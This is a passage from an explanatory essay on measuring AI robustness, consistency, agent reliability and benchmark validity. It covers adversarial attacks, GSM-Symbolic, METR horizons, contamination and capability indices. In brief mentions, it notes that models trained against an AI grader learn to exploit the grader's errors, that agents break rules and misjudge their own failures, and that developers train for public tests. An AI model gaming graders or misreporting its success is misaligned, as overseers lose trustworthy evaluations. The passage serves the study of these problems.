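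Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The rules are fixed, every move is visible, and a program can generate unlimited practice games against an opponent that is playing to win. But KataGo practised against itself, and such an odd strategy never came up in those games. As critics of neural networks would expect, the defended programs learned to counter particular versions of the trick without learning the general principle that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group.

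Language models show a similar mismatch. Developers have made some of them harder to manipulate by working directly on the problem, but more capable models have not reliably been more resistant. In 2026, testers still found brittle safeguards in a capable new model.

### Too little data, or the wrong patterns?

Lack of data explains some of the weakness. RobustBench lists two networks of the same design from October 2020, only one of which was trained with extra pictures. That one scored 65.87% under attack, against 57.14% for the other, and 91.10% on unaltered pictures, against 85.29%. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018, for simplified kinds of data, that learning to resist an adversary can require far more examples than learning to be accurate. But Bartoldson projects that robustness would improve very slowly even with unlimited data, and KataGo was vulnerable despite having plenty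 of games to learn from. Variety seems to matter more than quantity for KataGo, as it did for CLIP.

Another explanation is that networks use patterns that people ignore. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They altered training pictures very slightly so that an existing network put them in the wrong category, then relabelled each picture with that wrong category. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified unaltered photographs far better than chance.

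The new network could only have learned this from the tiny alterations, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs. On this account, the original network was using faint but useful patterns in the data, and the attacker had imitated them. Bartoldson's human study fits this well. An attack on a network trained to ignore such patterns has to change something that people also use, which may be why so many of those pictures fooled people.

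This also suggests why making a network more robust can lower its accuracy. In a simple example, one obvious pattern identifies the right category 95% of the time. There are also 1,000 faint patterns, each independently right 55% of the time, and a majority vote among them is right about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will favour the faint patterns, but an adversary who can reverse them all will make the network wrong almost every time. A network that uses only the obvious pattern scores 95% with or without the attack. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used a similar example in 2018 to argue that robustness and accuracy can conflict.

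The conflict between accuracy on attacked pictures and accuracy on unaltered ones seems real, but smaller than it first appeared. Between 2018 and 2024, the record networks improved on both. By 2024 their accuracy on unaltered pictures was about one point below the undefended network on the leaderboard, and about six points below the best networks of any kind. Both could not have improved if the trade-off were fixed, and people do well on both kinds of picture.

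Of these explanations, reliance on faint patterns has the best experimental support for images, and it helps explain the need for extra data. It applies less easily to Go. KataGo's trouble with rings seems more likely to arise because the network learned a rule well enough for ordinary positions and never had to learn it in full.

### When somebody is looking for the weak point

Someone using a network to sort holiday photographs can reasonably ignore these attacks. In the horse example, a chosen change moved the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one, so ordinary noise is very unlikely to have the same effect. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that even real attackers would seldom bother with invisible changes. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Accuracy under the 8/255 rule is therefore a poor predictor of how often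 a network will fail in normal use.

The reply is weaker where people gain from causing errors, as with fraud, spam and malicious software. An average score is misleading in these cases because attackers don't choose their inputs at random and can reuse the same weakness. A person who falls for a trick may learn from it, but every copy of a program has the same fault until its developer fixes it. The ring strategy even worked on Go programs from other developers.

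A search for inputs that cause errors doesn't have to be malicious. Training a model to earn high marks from an AI grader is in effect a search for the grader's mistakes, and longer training makes the search more thorough. A grader that is right on 99% of ordinary essays could still train a model badly if the model learns to write essays like the 1% the grader gets wrong.

For these uses, it would help to measure how much work finding a failure takes, as well as how often failures occur under a fixed attack. Researchers could give the same attackers the same access to each new generation of models and record how much computation they need to succeed. If that amount rose tenfold with every generation, robustness would be improving quickly, even if every model could still be fooled. If it stayed the same while scores on ordinary tests kept rising, the gap between average and worst-case performance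 would be growing.

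## Consistency on easy questions and long tasks

Most people who use a model aren't trying to make it fail, but it can still give them wrong or inconsistent answers. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot for a refund, for example, wants the right answer and expects the next passenger with the same ticket to get it too. Whether models' consistency is improving as fast as their capability depends a great deal on how researchers measure consistency.

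### Four attempts at the same question

Whereas pass@k, the measure that Yue and colleagues used, needs only one success in *k* attempts, pass^k counts a question as solved only if all *k* succeed. If a model has the same probability *p* of success on every attempt and the attempts are independent,

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A model that is right 97% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in four attempts, since the chance of four failures is less than one in a million. Its chance of succeeding all four times is only 89%.

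| Success per attempt | At least one success in four (pass@4) | Four successes in four (pass^4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 76% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 70% | 99% | 24% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | 99.9999% | 89% |

Only one ability improves in this table, but pass@4 rises mostly early and pass^4 mostly late. As success per attempt goes from 10% to 50%, pass@4 rises by 59 percentage points and pass^4 by 6. From 50% to 97%, pass@4 rises by 6 points and pass^4 by 82. A wide gap between peak ability (pass@4) and consistency (pass^4) is therefore normal partway through the improvement, and doesn't show that consistency has stalled.

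Real errors are seldom independent. Another model might also score 97% by always missing the same three questions out of 100 and always getting the rest right. Its pass@4 and pass^4 would both be 97%. Its errors would be easier to manage, because its developer could list the three questions and send them to a person.

### New numbers and irrelevant facts

A model can also be inconsistent across questions that differ only in their details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, tested this with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. They also wrote versions with extra conditions, and others with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

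In one of these, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the task is to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Models made the same kind of mistake when they subtracted the five small kiwis.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
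| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They also suspected contamination, because 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on typical new versions.

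The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the statistical test treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact. A score of 95% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points, so chance could easily produce a drop of three points. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, though they defend their own.

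They also found it telling that scores varied at all between sets that needed the same reasoning. For one version of Gemma 2, the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. But this model averaged 79%, and its scores varied less than those of a pupil with a 79% chance of getting each question right would. The standard deviation between sets of 100 questions was 3.0 points for the model, compared with an expected 4.1 for the pupil.

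These objections don't apply to the irrelevant statements, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, but some of those statements are arguably misleading. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39 instead of $60. Many people would probably do the same, since they expect a question to include only relevant information. Schoolchildren's scores on the same questions would help show how much of the drop is due to the models.

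The table also suggests progress. The irrelevant statement lowered o1-preview's score by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 32, and two extra conditions hardly affected o1-preview's score. These models are two years old, and the best evidence on how newer ones handle variants comes from a different test.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how consistently models answer easy questions. It includes the question about coffee mugs without steam and another about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, and each family has four closely related prompts built from one seed question.

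The best five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They scored 100% on family pass@4, the exam's measure of peak ability, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires success across both repeated attempts and related prompts. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent.

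How bad 85.8% is depends on how many answers have to be right. Four attempts at each of four prompts make 16 answers. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. (The scores rule out a requirement of just one answer per prompt. With 96% accuracy, errors could then spoil at most about 18% of families, even allowing for rounding, and one of the top five lost 19.5%.)

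So the best models must be dependable on most of the easy questions, with their errors concentrated in a few families. A model with 97% accuracy on four attempts per prompt would give about 65 wrong answers in all. If these fell in 14% of the families, each of those families would have three or four wrong answers out of 16.

Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Long reasoning also did not fix poor perception in ActiveVision and ClockBench. Because most of the errors are visual, the 85.8% figure probably understates how consistent the best models are on questions without pictures.

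A model that fails 3% of Kelly and colleagues' exam probably fails a smaller share of easy questions in general, because the exam contains only easy questions that had already caused errors. To choose the seeds, in May and June 2026, they asked five models each candidate question four times and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. They also required that a failure look absurd. With 20 answers per question, 18% of candidates would pass the first requirement by chance even if all five models were right 99% of the time on every question.

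This selection also makes the trend hard to interpret. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release. Some of that progress could be real, but some would appear even if the models hadn't improved. If a question qualified because a model made one unlucky slip, that model would usually get it right on a second test. Google's contest for new questions, open until 15 December, has the same problem, since it is for questions that today's models still get wrong.

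### Twelve measures for agents

Inconsistency does more harm when a model acts as an agent, using software tools to issue refunds or change files. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to define twelve measures of reliability under four headings.

- Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result each time, uses the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and spends similar amounts of time and money.
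- Robustness covers how much of its accuracy survives when tools fail, when data arrive in a new format, and when the user rewords the request.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a combined score for both.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm the violations could do.

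The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, then faced five rewordings of each request, tools that failed at random, and altered data formats.

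Over 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Newer agents broke fewer rules and were less overconfident. Most agents handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to rewording still varied a lot, and the newest models were only modestly better. This suggests that the problem Mirzadeh and colleagues were looking for had shrunk but not disappeared.

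The slow trend comes partly from the way the researchers define consistency. If *p* is the share of the five attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's score for consistent results on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

| Successes in five attempts | Consistency score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.00 |

A model's consistency score can fall as it starts to solve tasks it used to fail. An agent that improves from no successes to four drops from 1.00 to 0.36, though nearly any user would prefer the later version. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent that solves 16.7% of its tasks scores 0.80 for consistent results, while one that solves 52.8% scores 0.73.

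Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't rise automatically with accuracy. They reply to critics that ability guarantees reliability only when accuracy is perfect, and that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails on different tasks from run to run. They are right when the two agents are equally accurate. But the score is less suited to comparing a weak agent from 2024 with a strong one from 2026. Pass^5 would rise from 0% to about 33% for the agent that went from no successes to four in five.

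The test settings may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers turned off random token sampling where they could, but the suppliers of reasoning models don't allow this, so those models kept a source of variation that was removed from many older ones. Reasoning models were still generally more reliable than the others.

The best evidence for a real lag is that many agents can't tell when they have failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. On GAIA, newer agents estimated their overall success rate more accurately than older ones, but most were no better at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes, and some of the newest were worse. The consistency formula can't explain that. Perhaps obvious failures disappear first, leaving mistakes that are harder for the agent to notice. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for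 a company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

### Tasks finished half the time or four fifths of the time

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks, measures reliability differently. It times skilled people on tasks that mostly involve software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

success rate = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ)

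- *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.
- *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%. Neither number measures how long the model itself works, which is often much less time than a person would need.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
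| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 3 h 6 min | 19% or less |

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person half a day thus needs much shorter tasks to succeed even 80% of the time. If METR's curves held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes for Opus 4.5 and half an hour for Mythos Preview, assuming Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours.

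In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that success might fall with task length because an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The calculation is the same as for errors that accumulate and can't be repaired. If λ is the failure rate, the success rate on a task of length *t* is e^(−λ*t*). This is 50% when λ*t* is 0.693 and 80% when λ*t* is 0.223, so the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be about an hour and a half, more than three times the measured 80% horizon.

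The shortfall most likely arises because tasks differ in more than length. A model might always fail some tasks because it lacks a skill they need, and have a constant failure rate on the rest.

| Share of tasks the model always fails | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 32% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 16% | 9% |
| 20% | 0% |

A share of 16% reproduces the ratio for Opus 4.5, and 10% comes close to the highest possible ratio for Mythos Preview, but these shares are only illustrations. Other causes would have a similar effect, such as inaccurate estimates of how long tasks take people, or faulty tasks that nobody could pass. An agent might also make most of its mistakes early, for instance by misreading the instructions.

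If this explanation is right, much of the gap between the two horizons comes from uneven skills rather than random slips. Reducing the share of tasks the model cannot do from 16% to 10% would multiply the 80% horizon by 2.4 but the 50% horizon by only 1.1. Halving the failure rate on the other tasks would double both. Developers could tell which improvement a model needs by running the same short tasks many times. A model that fails the same tasks every time lacks a skill, while one that fails different tasks on each run needs to become more consistent.

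### Slower growth or a later start

METR's figures don't show the 80% horizon growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, the 80% horizon became almost seven times as long, and the 50% horizon at least 3.3 times as long. The 50% horizon could have grown as fast if its true value for Mythos Preview is above 33 hours, which is possible because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The margins of error are also wide, and METR revised its tasks and statistics between the two measurements.

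Comparing dates avoids part of this problem. METR reported a 50% horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was slightly shorter. Models therefore reached 80% success on tasks of about that length roughly seven months after they reached 50%. The lag was longer for Opus 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached a 50% horizon of an hour by February 2025, nine months earlier. These two comparisons fit a steady or shrinking lag better than a growing one, but they are too few to establish a trend.

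The Princeton study is therefore the main remaining evidence that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, and its strongest support is that agents are poor at recognising their own failures on open-ended tasks. *New Paper*, a post about the study, points out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, reliability would reach 100% in three years, though the researchers doubt that the trend will stay linear.

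They think an agent working alone in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its remaining failures stop mattering. At 1,000 refund requests a day, 97% accuracy means 30 mistakes a day, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one every hundred days. They don't believe that agents based on language models are on track to reach this level, with good reason, because the last few errors may be much harder to remove than the first. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate much lower accuracy.

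None of these tests is large enough to show whether a model has reached such a level. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts on representative tasks without failure. They would also need an answer key with almost no mistakes, or they would be measuring errors in the test.

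## What benchmark scores show about progress

Errors in tests can be far more common than the rare failures that Rabanser and colleagues want to rule out. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in repairing real software. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had flawed tests that rejected correct repairs. In June Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

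Mistakes like these can make models look worse than they are. If the tests for the 82 programming problems rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score 84%, and people might mistake a plateau there for a limit on what models can do. The real maximum is probably higher, since a flawed test can still accept some correct repairs. If every FrontierMath error had marked a right answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%.

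Faults can also inflate scores, for example when a test accepts a program that doesn't work. OpenAI's audit would mostly have missed such faults, because it covered problems that models failed, and lenient tests let models pass.

Benchmark scores depend on how answers are marked as well as on the questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 in July 2026 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In August the firm behind the index made its grading more robust and updated one of the tests, and the same model scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September the firm stopped counting slow but correct code as a failure in one test and corrected the answer key of another (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

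Experts can't recheck every question in every benchmark, so Truong and colleagues use statistics to choose which ones they should check. For instance, a question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong may have the wrong answer in its key. Stanford HAI reports that up to 84% of the questions flagged by this method were faulty. It also says that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, are invalid, but its chart labels that figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the study found 21 faulty questions in a test of 1,319, far fewer than 42% of the test.

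### Questions in the training data

Contamination makes models look better than they are. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right, its score is

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

If a model has memorised a fifth of the answers, it scores 68% when its true accuracy is 60%, and 96% when its true accuracy is 95%. Contamination therefore adds little to the scores of very good models, so a small gap between their scores on old and new questions doesn't prove that their training data were clean.

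A direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, but outsiders usually can't do this, and a search for matching words misses translations and paraphrases. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI instead wrote GSM1k, a version of GSM8K with about 1,200 new problems matched to the originals in difficulty and number of steps. Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to drop more. The leading models' scores fell very little. Every model could still solve many of the new problems, so the progress in arithmetic was real, though contamination had exaggerated some of it.

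Another method compares a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training data ended, as in the GPT-4 result that Mitchell mentions. LiveCodeBench records the date of each programming problem for this purpose. In its tests, the accuracy of a DeepSeek programming model dropped sharply on problems published after the model's release. The later problems might simply be harder, but then a model with more recent training data would probably do worse on them too. If only the older model does worse, contamination is more likely.

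Questions with a known release date stay uncontaminated only until companies collect new training data. The 2025 AIME was a good test that February, but GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on it ten months later, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* notes that contamination was by then a possible reason for the high score. Even a new competition can reuse an old idea, so something similar may already have been online.

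Companies can also raise a score by choosing what to submit. Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could privately test several versions of a model on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If a company tests ten equally good versions and publishes the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true level through luck alone. With a standard error of ten points, that is a gain of 15 points. For comparison, fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies in March 2026.

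### Private questions and the models that fell

Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026, partly to stop companies from training for the test. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that 60% of the weight now comes from questions that are private or have hidden answers, up from 40% in September. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both the September version and the new one. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, fell from 45 to 32.

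The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as open-weight, although its developer hadn't yet released the weights. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

IT之家 concludes that the new index removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. That may be right, and Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. But version 5 also gave much more weight to long tasks in which a model works as an agent, so GLM-5.3 could have fallen because it is worse at those tasks, even if it had never been trained on a test question.

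Testing each model on public and private questions of the same kind would separate the two explanations. AutomationBench, one of the nine tests, seems well suited to this because it has private tasks. It checks whether a model can complete office work across several business programs, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the firm uses 657 tasks withheld from the public. If GLM-5.3 did much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, while Claude did equally well on both, contamination or training for the test would be the likely explanation.

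Private questions also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the answer key, which is a serious problem because audits have found errors in public tests. A company can also practise on tasks it has written to resemble the hidden ones, as it can with the ARC games. The most capable models usually run on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the questions to those computers.

The evidence from fresh, dated and private questions suggests that contamination accounts for some of the differences between models, but not for most of the progress of the leading ones. It can't explain a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, and it would hardly leave Claude Opus 5.5 with the same score on an index with many more hidden answers. (The two versions contain different tests, though, so an equal score is only weak evidence of equal ability.)

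### Extracting a common factor

Even if the gains are real, they could come from one general ability or from many separate ones. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for over a century, because someone who does well on one mental test usually does well on others.

To look for a common factor, researchers might take the scores of 50 models on ten tests. They express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average model. Then they look for the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from model to model. If good models tend to be good at everything, this one number captures most of the differences between them. When every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation it captures for *k* tests is

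(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

| Correlation between any two of ten tests | Variation captured by one number |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 82% |

In 2023, David Ilić applied factor analysis to the benchmark scores of 1,232 language models and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These findings are compatible, since three abilities that usually rise together can show up as a single factor. Both studies covered models much weaker than today's.

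### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models of different ages on one scale, even if they never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

- *c* is the model's general capability.
- *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%.
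- *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability.

Software fits these values for all models and benchmarks at once, so that the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Results from a model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

In this invented example, both tests have a steepness of 0.2.

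| Model's ECI | Easier test (difficulty 130) | Harder test (difficulty 150) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

Capability rises by ten points per row, but scores on the easier test rise mostly in the early rows and scores on the harder test mostly in the later ones. Scores on two tests can therefore rise at different speeds even when both depend on the same ability, as they did for the long and short problems in the 20-step calculation.

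Epoch AI's index shows fast progress. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still holds, Astra's 17-point gain over GPT-5 would mean a tenfold increase in time horizon. The top-scoring model is also replaced sooner than it used to be. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

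However, the index can't show whether progress has one source, because its formula gives each model a single capability score. A model that improved greatly at mathematics and not at all at tracing ropes would still get a higher ECI. The score also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, widely used and economically valuable, and companies have good reason to train their models for those.

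Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For example, Claude Opus 5 had a general ECI of 159 and a software ECI of 161, which means it did as well on software tests as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 161. But Epoch scales these indices to the same level as the general one, so they can't show that models as a whole are better at software than at mathematics. Epoch, whose researchers had funding from Google DeepMind, calls the method an early attempt. Artificial Analysis has since adopted a similar approach for its Progress Index, described in its *AI Trends*.

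### Correlation without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many separate abilities can produce a common factor in test scores. If there are 100 independent skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random, any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, a single factor would capture 64% of the variation in scores, even though no general ability exists.

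Another, simpler explanation is that companies work on many skills at once, so newer AI models tend to be better at all of them. Here are invented scores for twelve models, four from each of three years.

| Year | Mathematics scores | Writing scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 or 25 | 15 or 25 |
| 2 | 45 or 55 | 45 or 55 |
| 3 | 75 or 85 | 75 or 85 |

Each year has one model for every combination of mathematics and writing scores, so the correlation between the two within any year is zero. Across all twelve models it is 0.96, because both skills improved over time. This would happen even if separate teams trained the two skills with separate data.

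Comparing models of about the same age removes most of this effect, and the results are less uniform. Kimi K3 came first in a vote on website code but solved only about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, while some rivals solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. No model led all nine tests when Artificial Analysis launched version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in three, GPT-6 Astra in two, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in a test of command-line work. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place overall the next day with 59 points, according to Google in PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

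These specialities don't rule out a general ability, since people with the same IQ also have different strengths. Experiments would be better evidence than correlations. If training on mathematics alone also improved writing and perception, the skills would have something in common that training can improve. The reinforcement learning experiments on small models showed only limited transfer of this kind. So the common factor is a useful summary of how good a model is, but it gives little reason to expect that improving a strong skill will also improve a weak one.

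### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues measure how uneven a model is directly. They take the human comparison described earlier and clip extreme values, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't swamp everything else:

*z* = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*))

- *x* is the model's score.
- *μ* and *σ* are the human mean and standard deviation.
- *C* is the limit, for example 3. A model that is 8 standard deviations above the human mean counts as 3 above.

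The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of these *z* values across the *N* tests:

*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²]

Here *z̄* is the average of the *z* values. A model that is the same distance above people on every test, or the same distance below them on every test, has an index of 0. The highest possible index is *C*. With only two tests, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values.

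Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two Google models. The last row of the table is an addition.

| | AIME (out of 15) | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 | *z* | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 15.00 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two Gemini models, which Morris and colleagues read as a sign that the newer model is smoother. The newer model improved far more on the puzzles (about 1.5 standard deviations) than on the competition (0.3). But it had little room to improve on the competition, because the older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was already within two points of the maximum.

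The last row shows that any model with perfect scores on both tests has an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities are on harder problems. A model that can prove new theorems and one that knows only school mathematics could both get a perfect score on the AIME. As models approach perfect scores on both tests, the index approaches a number that depends only on the human scores. Oddly, a model with two perfect scores also doesn't count as completely smooth.

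If the AIME baseline were ordinary adults instead of competition entrants, the limit would also apply. Suppose these adults averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both Gemini models would then be more than 8 standard deviations above the mean, which the limit would reduce to 3, and their indices would be 2.01 and 1.27. If a model kept improving at mathematics but not at puzzles, the index would stay the same while the real gap grew.

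The approach still has some value despite these problems. Morris and colleagues offer the two-test calculation only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future research. A version with many tests, none close to saturation, would be much more informative.

### A profile of ten abilities

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a broader set of tests in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as an AI that matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. They measured progress towards it by scoring AI systems out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence.

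| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but three of the ten scores didn't change. The standard deviation across the abilities rose from 2.7 to 3.1, so by this measure GPT-5 was more uneven than GPT-4. That rise is small, and it is weak evidence because GPT-4 had four zeros and GPT-5 had two full scores, either of which can hide progress. The comparison may also be out of date, since GPT-5 is more than a year old.

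A model's scores on individual abilities show more than its total score. A model with 57 points could be mediocre at everything or, like GPT-5, excellent at mathematics but unable to form lasting memories. Whether the zero for memory is a defect of neural networks depends partly on what counts as the model, because the software around a network can store notes for later sessions.

Weighting the ten abilities equally is convenient, but someone who needs a model to transcribe interviews will care far more about hearing than about mathematics.

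### Averages and the work people actually do

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that this mismatch is predictable. A benchmark tests a system on one mixture of tasks, but every organisation has its own mixture. The system will do worse in use than on the benchmark if the organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

The same invented model can therefore suit one firm and fail another.

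| Task | Model's error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of work at a software firm | Share of work at an inspection firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 2% | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| Writing letters | 5% | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| Reading dials | 40% | 5% | 0% | 60% |
| **Average error rate** | | **5.0%** | **2.6%** | **25.7%** |

The benchmark overstates the software firm's errors and badly understates the inspection firm's. It would also misstate progress. If the next model made no coding errors but was otherwise the same, the benchmark's error rate would fall by about a quarter, to 3.8%. The inspection firm's error rate would fall only from 25.7% to 25.5%, so its staff could fairly say they had seen no progress.

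Gans suggests that companies report results for each type of task, so users can apply their own weights. He also argues that an organisation may want to examine its own mix of tasks before relying on a model, since this can reveal useful repairs that a public score doesn't show. This works only if the categories are narrow enough. A score for "vision" would not help the inspection firm much if the model could name objects but not read dials.

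### A test that could settle the dispute

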